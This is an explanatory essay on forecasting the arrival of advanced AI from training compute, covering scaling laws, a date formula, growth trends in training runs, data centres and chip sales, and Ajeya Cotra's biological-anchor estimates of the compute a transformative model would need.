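# Training compute and the timing of advanced AI

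## How can an amount of computation set a date?

Compute-based forecasting estimates when AI will reach some level of ability. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a system that good, then how much computation developers will be able to put into training in each coming year. The forecast is the first year in which developers will have enough. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec was already using the brain's computing power to forecast when human-level AI would arrive, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The best-known modern version is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, explains Cotra's logic in terms of money, with the forecast date being when AI labs can afford to train a big enough model on the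 hardest tasks people do.

Computation may seem an odd thing to date a technology by, since AI also needs data, researchers and ideas. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, gave the reasons in a 2022 guide to Cotra's report. Computation has a standard unit, which data and algorithms lack. Many methods that now work well had sat in the literature for decades and became competitive only when researchers got hold of bigger machines. Computation had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, against a 44-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2012. (The 44-fold figure comes from image classifiers; later estimates for frontier models came out faster.)

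### The units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s, the number of FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or data centre. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. It includes pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of text, and the reinforcement learning that follows, in which it practises tasks and gets a score. Pretraining compute is proportional to the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the amount of data, because the whole network runs on every example. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP. The largest runs have since passed 10^26, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an increase of three orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

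A company's largest training run uses only part of its chips, because the company also needs them for inference and other research. Inference compute is what a trained model uses when it runs, including any reasoning before it answers. R&D compute is what a developer uses for research, including both experiments and training runs, and it makes up most of AI companies' compute spending. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how large a share of a company's compute the largest run could take.

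### Why more computation has meant lower error

A language model in pretraining guesses the next word or word fragment, and its loss measures how badly it guesses on average. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here C is compute, L∞ is a level of loss that no amount of compute can get below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to experiments. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the curve became famous because it holds over many orders of magnitude, which lets a laboratory forecast the loss of a very expensive model by training a few small ones.

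The exponent α is small, which matters a good deal for dates. If it is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and halving that excess takes roughly a million times the compute. Loss therefore falls steadily only while developers keep multiplying the compute they use.

The curve also depends on how compute is divided between model size and training data. Kaplan's group had concluded that model size should grow much faster than the dataset as compute increases. A later team then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but with four times the data, and Chinchilla performed better. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that small experiments account for discrepancies between these two studies, and that scaling estimates in general are hard to reproduce and are unreliable when they come from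 small models. Scaling "laws" are therefore less dependable than the name suggests. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that the pattern has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, which is a better record than most extrapolations in technology have.

The bigger difficulty is getting from loss to ability. A forecaster wants to know when a system will be able to do a job, but the curve predicts only how well it will guess words. Bengio and colleagues cite the addition of large numbers, where models improved sharply once researchers prompted them to work step by step, a jump that the smooth curve did not show. Forecasters therefore have to estimate the compute requirement, meaning the training compute that a given ability needs with the algorithms of a stated year, from the brain or from trends in benchmark scores, or else guess it.

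### What supply consists of

Four quantities multiply to give the training compute within a developer's reach. They are its spending on hardware, the FLOP/s that each dollar buys (price-performance), the length of the run, and utilisation, which is the share of the chips' rated speed that the run achieves. With round, invented numbers: $3 billion at $30,000 a chip buys 100,000 chips. If each has a rated speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and the run achieves 40% of that for 100 days, the total is about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. (A forecaster who prices computation by the rented chip-hour has already paid for the length of the run and must not multiply by it again.)

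Two of the four soon reach their limits. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so raising it from 40% can multiply compute by at most 2.5. Among the 22 models for which Epoch AI had estimates, it rose by only about 1.1x a year. Run length has contributed much more, but Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* treats a year as the practical maximum, and extending the 100-day run to a year would multiply compute by 3.65. Together, these gains would multiply compute by about nine, less than one order of magnitude, so growth over a decade has to come from more spending and better chips.

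Algorithmic progress is the yearly factor by which new methods cut the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, a run of 10^27 FLOP today performs as well as a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP would have a year ago. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by all such gains since a stated base year. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it grows about 10x a year, which is the rounded-down product of 1.5x from hardware, 2.5x from investment and 3x from algorithms. Without the algorithmic factor, the growth is about 4x a year. The paper warns that each factor is uncertain and that the uncertainties compound.

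Cotra stated her requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, so the supply she compared with it had to be measured in 2020-equivalent FLOP too. Anyone who lowers the requirement to account for better algorithms and also includes those algorithms in effective compute counts the same progress twice.

### The date formula

Let C be the effective compute of the largest run today, g the factor by which it grows each year, and R the requirement. After t years the supply is C × g^t. Setting this equal to R and taking logarithms gives

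years to threshold = log(R/C) / log(g)

With base-ten logarithms, the numerator is the number of orders of magnitude of compute still needed, and the denominator is the number gained each year.

In an example with made-up numbers, C is 10^27 and R is 10^33, so six orders of magnitude remain. If training compute grows 10x a year, the wait is 6 years. At 4x a year, each year covers only 0.6 of an order of magnitude, and the wait is about 10 years. The table also shows the wait if the true requirement is a hundred times smaller or larger.

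| Requirement R (FLOP) | Wait at 10x a year | Wait at 4x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^31 | 4 years | 6.6 years |
| 10^33 | 6 years | 10.0 years |
| 10^35 | 8 years | 13.3 years |

A hundredfold error in R moves the date by only 2 years if compute grows 10x a year, or 3.3 years if it grows 4x, however far away the threshold is. The effect of an error in g is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude left to cover. In the toy case, assuming 4x growth when the true rate is 10x makes the forecast four years too late. The same mistake would add eight years over a gap of twelve orders of magnitude, and little more than one year over a gap of two. Uncertainty about g therefore matters most for distant thresholds, while uncertainty about R becomes more important as a threshold gets close.

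Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that Cotra and a later modeller, Tom Davidson, expected effective compute to grow about 3.6x a year in their forecasts, and that it grew about 10.7x. In the formula, the faster growth cuts any wait by nearly half. Over the roughly twelve orders of magnitude at issue, it brings the date forward by ten years. R would have to be wrong by more than five orders of magnitude to shift the date as much. Errors that large are possible, since the medians of Cotra's own alternative estimates of R range from about 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP.

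The formula also treats g as constant, but it may change. If growth in the toy case runs at 10x for three years and then drops to 4x, the wait is 8 years. A software feedback loop, in which AI improves the algorithms that produce better AI, would instead raise g.

### Earliest date, latest date, best guess

"Year 6" in the toy case can mean three different things. If R is *necessary*, nobody can cross the threshold with less compute, so year 6 is the earliest possible date. If R is *sufficient*, anyone with that much compute can build the system, so year 6 is the latest date, give or take the length of a training run. If compute is only the best *predictor*, the quantity that ability has followed most closely, then year 6 is a central guess and the true date could be earlier or later.

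The claim a forecast supports depends on where its R came from. Cotra's R is for an unusually brute-force route, in which one enormous model learns by trial and error. A cleverer route might need far less compute, so advanced AI could arrive before the date her R gives. Epoch AI's guide calls the brute-force date a "soft upper bound". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the method, used the same point to argue for shorter timelines. He argued that either the current approach succeeds soon or people looking for a different one find it before the compute date. To give a true earliest date, a forecaster would need to know the least compute that any possible algorithm could need, and estimates based on known methods cannot provide that.

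A claim that advanced AI needs a certain amount of compute can still hold under a condition. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky argues that if AI has to train on tasks where a single attempt takes a very long time, it is hard to see enough compute existing by 2036. This argument sets an earliest date only if developers can't avoid such training by breaking long tasks into short ones.

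The latest date is also open to doubt, because having the compute may not be enough. Training also takes researchers, experiments and a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task, and Karnofsky grants that arranging those tries may be prohibitively hard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, objects that forecasters have assumed, not demonstrated, that brain-equivalent compute leads to general intelligence. Karnofsky argues that by 2060, on Cotra's projections, even extremely large training runs would be affordable, and researchers would have had some forty years to clear the other obstacles. From this he gets a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2060, and he would find anything from 25% to 75% reasonable, so 2060 is far from a firm latest date.

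*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on how well compute predicts capability. The researchers collected scores on six benchmarks from about 7,000 model checkpoints released between 2022 and 2026. They estimated the best score attainable at each level of pretraining compute, fitting the curve to older models and testing it on newer ones. The coverage error stayed below 2% on four of the six benchmarks. In mathematics, the score attainable with the same compute kept rising, so a forecast based on pretraining compute alone would have dated a mathematical threshold too late.

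Compute, spending, staff and data have all grown together for years, so a trend that fits one of them will tend to fit the others. While they keep growing together, a forecast hardly depends on which of them causes progress, but it depends heavily on this once compute slows and the others do not. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete is proportional to growth in compute. Past trends cannot establish this, because the other inputs were growing at the same time.

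### A date for what?

R belongs to a capability threshold, a defined level of performance, and a date without one cannot be right or wrong. These are the thresholds that matter most in the forecasts:

- Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Cotra's version is a single trained model, many copies of which would together have that effect.
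- An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
- A superhuman AI researcher, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, can automate the whole of AI research and development, including the choice of what to try next.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI, in the same model, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence lies well beyond that.
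- A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. It becomes a threshold when a forecaster picks a length, such as a month.

Milestones in AI capability can be years apart. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy compares AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, with AI that could do all of them. His best guess is that the second needs 10,000 times more effective compute. If effective compute grew 10x a year, that increase would take 4 years. At 4x a year, it would take 6.6. The median in his simulation is only 3 years, because investment and AI's help with research speed up growth along the way.

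Wording alone can change a forecast more than any of this. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of human occupations. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from the wording of the questions.

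## How fast is the computation used to train AI growing?

The training compute of the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, according to the November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. This growth is the part of g in the date formula that comes from computation, and it excludes gains from better algorithms. Forecasts also quote the lower growth rates of data centres, single companies and chip sales. Confusing these rates can shift a forecast by years. Growing by three orders of magnitude takes 4.3 years at 5x a year, but 7.5 years at 2.5x, the rate for chip sales.

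### Estimates up to 2024

The first widely quoted figure was much higher. In its 2018 post *AI and Compute*, OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is growth of more than 11x a year. That pace did not last. If the largest runs had kept growing that fast after GPT-3 in May 2020, xAI's Grok 4 would have used about 8 × 10^28 FLOP in July 2025. It is estimated to have used about 5 × 10^26, roughly 160 times less.

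OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was a poor guide to what came next. Most of the compute used for AlphaGo Zero and the related program AlphaGo Master went into simulating games to produce training data. In Epoch AI's analysis of frontier models up to May 2024, training compute grew 3.3x a year from 2018 when these two programs were included and 4.2x a year when they were excluded.

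Jaime Sevilla and colleagues studied a longer period in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). They found that training compute doubled roughly every 20 months before about 2010. After deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) became popular, it doubled about every six months, or 4x a year. From around 2016, they saw a separate group of very large models whose training compute started 10 to 100 times higher than that of other models but doubled only about every ten months.

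The 2024 analysis had three times as many compute estimates and a simpler definition of the frontier, which counted a model if it was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. Training compute for these models grew by an average of 5.3x a year from 2010 (90% confidence interval 4.9x to 5.7x), but growth slowed to about 4.2x a year after 2018 (3.6x to 4.9x). The analysis tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments could grow quickly by using more of the hardware researchers could already get, but past about 10^22 FLOP, developers had to build large dedicated clusters. Language models followed a similar pattern a little later. Their training compute grew 9.5x a year from 2017 as they caught up with the rest of the field, and growth for the largest of them slowed to about 5x a year around 2020.

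To check the growth rate, Epoch AI's researchers projected forwards from GPT-3. Growth of 4x a year gives 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4 × 10^25 for Google's Gemini Ultra, close to their direct estimates of 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25. This is a weak test, because both models were in the data used to calculate the growth rate. A forecaster in mid-2020 would have found rates from 3.2x to 6.9x a year, depending on which models they included, and would have projected between about 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. Estimates from short periods are even less certain. For models released between February 2022 and May 2024, the best estimate was 4.4x a year, with an interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

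### Runs, sites, companies and chips

Four data series now describe the growth of AI compute. The last three measure capacity in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip.

| What grows | Growth per year | Period | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest language-model training runs | 5x (90% interval 4x to 6x) | Since 2020 | Estimates of each model's FLOP |
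| Largest single data centre | About 3.3x (doubling every 7 months) | Since August 2024 | Satellite images and building permits |
| OpenAI's total compute | About 4x | End of 2023 to end of 2025 | OpenAI's figures for its electrical power |
| AI chips sold worldwide each quarter | 2.5x | Since 2024 | Financial reports and company disclosures |

Epoch AI calculated the interval in the first row by estimating each model's compute and fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those estimates. The interval reflects the scatter of the models around that line. It can't account for models whose compute nobody outside the company that trained them can estimate, which has become a serious problem since 2025.

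The first record for the largest single AI data centre in Epoch AI's count is Colossus 1, an xAI (now SpaceXAI) site in Memphis that had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024. The record rose to 760,000 by May 2026, at Meta's Prometheus site, and to 1.5 million by November, at Colossus 2. The trend is based on nine records in 21 months, so it could easily change. Extending it to January 2028 gives a little over 5 million H100-equivalents, but the largest known site due by then, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million. Other companies could still announce a larger one, but Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so they would have to start soon.

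OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has directly disclosed its total capacity over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used chip specifications and assumptions about which chips OpenAI was using to convert these figures into computing capacity equivalent to 103,000, 386,000 and about 1.7 million H100s, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the last figure. Power capacity roughly tripled each year, and compute grew faster because newer chips do more computation per watt.

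Figures for the other developers have to be pieced together from financial filings, analysts' estimates and data-centre records. Google DeepMind had perhaps 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The interval is wide, from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and other uses. Anthropic had about 1.2 million.

Data on spending are more recent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that compute spending is rising about 3x a year at OpenAI and 4x at Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A dollar buys more computation each year, so a tripling of spending at OpenAI is consistent with a quadrupling of compute.

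Worldwide, the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew roughly 6x in 2023, as companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5x a year since. Epoch AI finds some evidence that growth is still slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had not appeared in the company's reported sales by July 2026. But according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs (Google's own AI chips) doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. One quarter from one supplier doesn't establish a trend, but it makes a steep decline in the growth rate less likely.

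The sales figures are estimates because most chip designers do not disclose exact numbers, though Nvidia has revealed more than the others (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025, *AI Chip Sales Documentation*). When a company's figures cover more than one quarter, Epoch AI spreads them evenly across the quarters, which blurs the timing of any speed-up or slowdown.

Sales also differ from the stock of chips in existence. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the stock tripled in 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were operating. After a surge in sales, the stock grows faster than sales for a while because it started small. For example, if yearly sales are 1, 6, 15 and 37.5 (a 6x jump followed by steady 2.5x growth), the stock is 1, 7, 22 and 59.5. Its growth falls from 7x to 3.1x to 2.7x and approaches 2.5x. If sales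 keep growing at their present rate, the stock will not keep tripling each year.

### What the growth consists of

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in the largest training runs grew 4.17x a year, as chip speed rose 1.41x, the number of chips 1.69x and the length of runs 1.53x. The three factors multiply to only about 3.6x because developers disclose different details for different models. Measured in logarithms, since the factors multiply, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, run length for a third and chip speed for the rest. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which uses data on more than 500 systems, also attributes the growth in training compute mainly to larger machines.

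A forecaster judging whether the growth is affordable needs to know how much of the rise in cost comes from longer runs and how much from more or costlier hardware. Epoch AI estimates that training costs are growing 3.5x a year. That figure includes the cost of longer runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by 1.4x a year since 2020. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 leaves growth of 2.5x a year in the value of the hardware in use at any one moment.

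| Source of growth | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| More money in hardware at one time | 2.5x | Not estimated |
| Longer runs | 1.4x | 1.3x to 1.5x |
| Price-performance | 1.49x | 1.36x to 1.66x |
| Product | 5.2x | |

By this calculation, higher spending on hardware accounts for a bit more than half of the growth, and longer runs and cheaper computation account for a fifth to a quarter each. Multiplied together, the three factors come close to the observed 5x, though partly by luck, because the data series cover different years. An older paper, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), found that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (95% interval 2.0x to 3.1x). It used amortised costs, which charge each run only for the share of the hardware's working life that it uses. With price-performance improving at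 its longer-run rate of about 1.35x a year, that would explain growth of only 3.2x a year. The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but spending is the largest contributor either way, and Epoch AI says the same of the whole period since 2010.

Price-performance has also improved very unevenly. According to Epoch AI, the computation that an average dollar of chip spending bought rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A forecast based on either period alone would have been badly wrong. The measure also uses chips' rated peak speeds, and actual training can speed up by less than those ratings suggest.

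Increasing the length of training runs is the source of growth most likely to disappear soon, since Epoch AI expects the longest runs to reach a practical limit around 2027. If nothing replaced it, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

### Experiments, training and customers

AI developers use most of their research compute for work other than the final training runs of the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

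That estimate covered one company in one year and might have been a fluke. Two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, then disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the models each company had published, and got 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The error bars are wide, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12% if one family of video models is excluded. These percentages are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of the FLOP is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, all three companies, which differ greatly in size, spent most of their R&D compute budgets on something other than final runs.

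Serving customers takes another large part of AI companies' compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and inference, after a larger share went to R&D in 2024. Press reports compiled by Epoch AI suggest that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. About 27% of that went to serving paying customers, down from 44% a year earlier, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. Anthropic also told investors that customers wanted more compute than it had, so the 27% depends on how much compute the company chose to give them as well as on demand.

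### How long the rates can differ

The compute used in a company's largest training runs can grow 5x a year while its computing capacity grows 4x, largely because the first is a total, in FLOP, and the second is a rate, in FLOP/s. If runs get 1.4x longer each year, the capacity working on the largest run needs to grow only about 3.6x a year for the FLOP to grow 5x. OpenAI's capacity grew faster than that.

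Once training runs stop getting longer, a run's compute can grow faster than its developer's total only by taking a larger share of the chips. If half of a company's compute goes to R&D and a tenth of that to final runs, the final runs use 5% of the total, which leaves plenty of room at first. If they count as a single run that grows 5x a year while the company's compute grows 4x, the run's share rises by a quarter each year and would take over 13 years to reach 100%. If the company's growth drops to 2.5x a year, the share doubles annually and would reach 100% in a little over four years. No developer would allow that, because experiments and customers need chips too. If the developer capped the share at a quarter, the run would reach that cap in a little over two years at the same growth rates. After that, the run could grow only as fast as the company's total compute.

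The largest data centre is doubling in size every seven months, but its size does not strictly limit a training run, because developers can join sites together. Epoch AI notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters.

Leading developers also can't keep increasing their compute faster than the world's total grows. The top five, including OpenAI and Anthropic, together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to recommender systems, smaller developers and non-language models. In an illustration from Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their capacity each year while the world's triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. After that, their growth has to fall to the world's rate unless chip production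 speeds up, which would take an enormous increase in investment. With chip sales growing 2.5x a year, rather than the 3x in the illustration, the developers would reach this limit sooner.

For a threshold one or two years away, the growth rate of training runs is the natural estimate of compute growth. For a threshold ten years away, the growth rate of world chip production is a better estimate, because the faster rates will have to fall to match it. Constant 5x growth over the whole period would require either a sharp acceleration in world chip output or another way to keep training compute growing faster than chip production.

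### The missing estimates since 2025

The 5x trend is well supported up to early 2025. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data after that is limited for closed frontier models, whose developers keep the details private. In September 2026, more than a year after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. No published estimate is known for the closed models of 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.

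If the compute used in the largest training run had kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. The hardware for a run of that size exists. A site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, running at 40% of its rated speed, could finish one in about eleven weeks. The public record doesn't show whether anyone has done so.

A company can expand its total compute quickly and produce a better model without a larger training run. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as the successor to GPT-4.5, which had come out that February, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute. OpenAI seems to have gained more from extended reinforcement learning on a smaller model than it would have from another pretraining run on the scale of GPT-4.5. Its total compute roughly quadrupled over the same year, so an outsider who estimated GPT-5's training compute from OpenAI's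 data centres would have guessed much too high.

The spending figures are ambiguous in the same way. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Spending could have risen this much because the company's largest runs kept growing on the old trend, or because it ran many more experiments without making its largest run any bigger.

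This makes C uncertain in the date formula, as well as g. A forecaster in late 2026 who assumes that the trend continued starts from 4 × 10^27 FLOP. One who trusts only published estimates starts from 5 × 10^26. Even if both expect 5x growth per year from then on, their dates for the same threshold will be about 16 months apart.

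## How much compute would be needed if the brain is the guide?

The human brain is the only proven general intelligence, so forecasters have long used it to estimate R, the compute requirement in the date formula. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Joseph Carlsmith, 2020) estimates that a computer with the right software would need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to do every cognitive task the brain can do. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough.

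Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. One method is to count the signals that cross the brain's synapses, the junctions between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each passing on 0.1 to 2 signals a second. Ajeya Cotra told the podcaster Daniel Filan that imitating one signal takes 1 to 10 FLOP. Multiplying the low figures gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the high ones gives 2 × 10^16. Carlsmith's range also covers the changes by which the brain learns, and its upper end is a few times higher.

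This count could be too low if neurons do a lot of computing internally. The brain has about a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, so computation inside neurons would dominate the total only if imitating a neuron took over a thousand times as much compute as imitating a synapse. Cotra told Filan that Carlsmith had looked into many places where the brain might do extra computation and found most of them implausible. She also granted that people vary a lot in how convincing they find this kind of argument.

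The other methods are rougher checks. One takes a part of the brain whose job computers can already do and scales up the compute for that job to the whole brain. Moravec did this with the retina in the 1980s and estimated 10^13 operations per second for the whole brain. Another uses Landauer's principle, a law of physics that sets the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. A brain running on about 20 watts at body temperature can erase at most roughly 7 × 10^21 bits per second, which caps its computation given an assumption about how many erasures an operation takes. Carlsmith also looked at how much information parts of the brain send one another.

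### A childhood's worth of computation

The brain's speed gives the size of computer needed to run a mind, but not the compute needed to train one. Moravec's forecast left out training. He expected supercomputers to reach 10^13 operations per second by about 2010 and strong AI to arrive with them. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI did not arrive with them. Cotra told Filan that forecasts of this kind underestimate how hard it is to find the right program, even with a computer that could run it.

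The simplest way to include training is to count the computation a brain does while growing up. A person takes about 10^9 seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, so the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

Training runs passed this figure years ago. PaLM, a Google language model, used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 used around 20 lifetimes' worth and Grok 4 around 500. Even at the top of Carlsmith's range, a lifetime comes to 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of what Grok 4 used.

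None of these models has been transformative, so a lifetime's worth of computation has not been enough with the methods developers have used. This doesn't show that the brain is faster than Carlsmith thought, because the two totals cover different work. A newborn's brain has a structure that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while a neural network usually starts from random numbers. Advanced AI still may not need far more than 10^24 FLOP. If Carlsmith's central figure is right, every adult has learned with about that much computation, so a sufficient learning process exists, although nobody knows how to program it.

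### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 report gives six estimates of the compute requirement, called anchors. Each has a wide probability distribution and a weight, which is her probability that the true minimum lies roughly where that anchor predicts. All the figures assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What the estimate starts from | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
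| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same network, learning from hours or days at a time | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10^38 | 15% |
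| Evolution | All the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | No estimate | 10% |

The lifetime anchor's median is far above 10^24 FLOP because Cotra expected machines to learn much less efficiently than children. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and DeepMind's AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes. She also cited a comparison by Paul Christiano, one of her advisers, in which human-made things typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture as their natural counterparts. She settled on a factor of 1,000, which she called somewhat arbitrary, and got a median of 10^27 FLOP.

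She then adjusted the distribution to account for the amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She argued that if 10^24 FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one. She gave no probability to amounts below the 10^23 FLOP used for AlphaStar, and discounted the range from there to 10^27 FLOP, with smaller discounts towards the top. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution and raised its median to 10^28 FLOP.

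The argument was weaker than it looked in 2020. At the price Cotra assumed, 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a training run the size of GPT-4's would have cost about $200 million. Large companies could have afforded that, but none had yet spent it. Her conclusion has held up better than her reason for it, because developers have since trained models across most of the range she discounted, using better algorithms than were available in 2020.

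### Working out a neural-network anchor

The three neural-network anchors carry 65% of the weight. They assume that a transformative model would be a network like those of 2020, scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. Cotra calculated the requirement as

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, a subjective second covers three or four words of text. H is the effective horizon length, the subjective time that must pass before the trainer can tell whether a change made the model better or worse. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples, each H subjective seconds long.

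Cotra set F at 10^16 FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. In her interview with Filan, she explained that a transformative model might not need all of a person's abilities, which could reduce the compute needed by a factor of ten, but that human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than nature's. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and have fewer pixels.

The number of parameters, P, follows from F. Typical networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run, and Cotra thought a model would need to run 0.1 to 10 times a second to keep up with human speech and reactions. That gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She chose about 30, so P is 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a brain.

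Elsewhere in the report, Cotra works an example with K = 1,700 and α = 0.8. With these values, a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters needs about 6.5 × 10^14 training examples, or roughly two per parameter. The medium-horizon anchor covers values of H from 1,000 to 1,000,000 seconds, and the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about 32,000 seconds, close to nine hours. The result is

10^16 × (3.2 × 10^4) × (6.5 × 10^14) ≈ 2 × 10^35 FLOP

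Cotra combined whole probability distributions, not just their central values, and her median was about seven times lower, at 3 × 10^34. In the date formula, a factor of seven changes the date by ten months if effective compute grows 10x a year.

The short-horizon anchor uses horizon lengths (H) from 1 to 1,000 seconds, and the long-horizon anchor uses lengths from about 12 days to 32 years. Compute is proportional to H, so a model that needs a thousand times more experience to judge each change needs a thousand times more compute. Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

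### Why the horizon might be long or short

Cotra's case for long horizons began with how slowly machines learn. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota trained on 7,000 years of play, while professional players of such games train for a few years. She thought a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person, and she doubted that researchers could write a learning algorithm that good by hand. She thought training would instead have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, a process researchers call meta-learning. Animals evolved this ability over generations that lasted months or years. A trainer might likewise have to watch two models learn for months before knowing which learned better.

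She tested the idea on the smaller problem of training a model to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She assumed a network larger than a bee's brain but smaller than a mouse's, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and a horizon of one hour. The formula gives about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at her price for compute. That could explain why nobody had trained such a model by 2020, but a fundamental flaw in the training method would also explain it.

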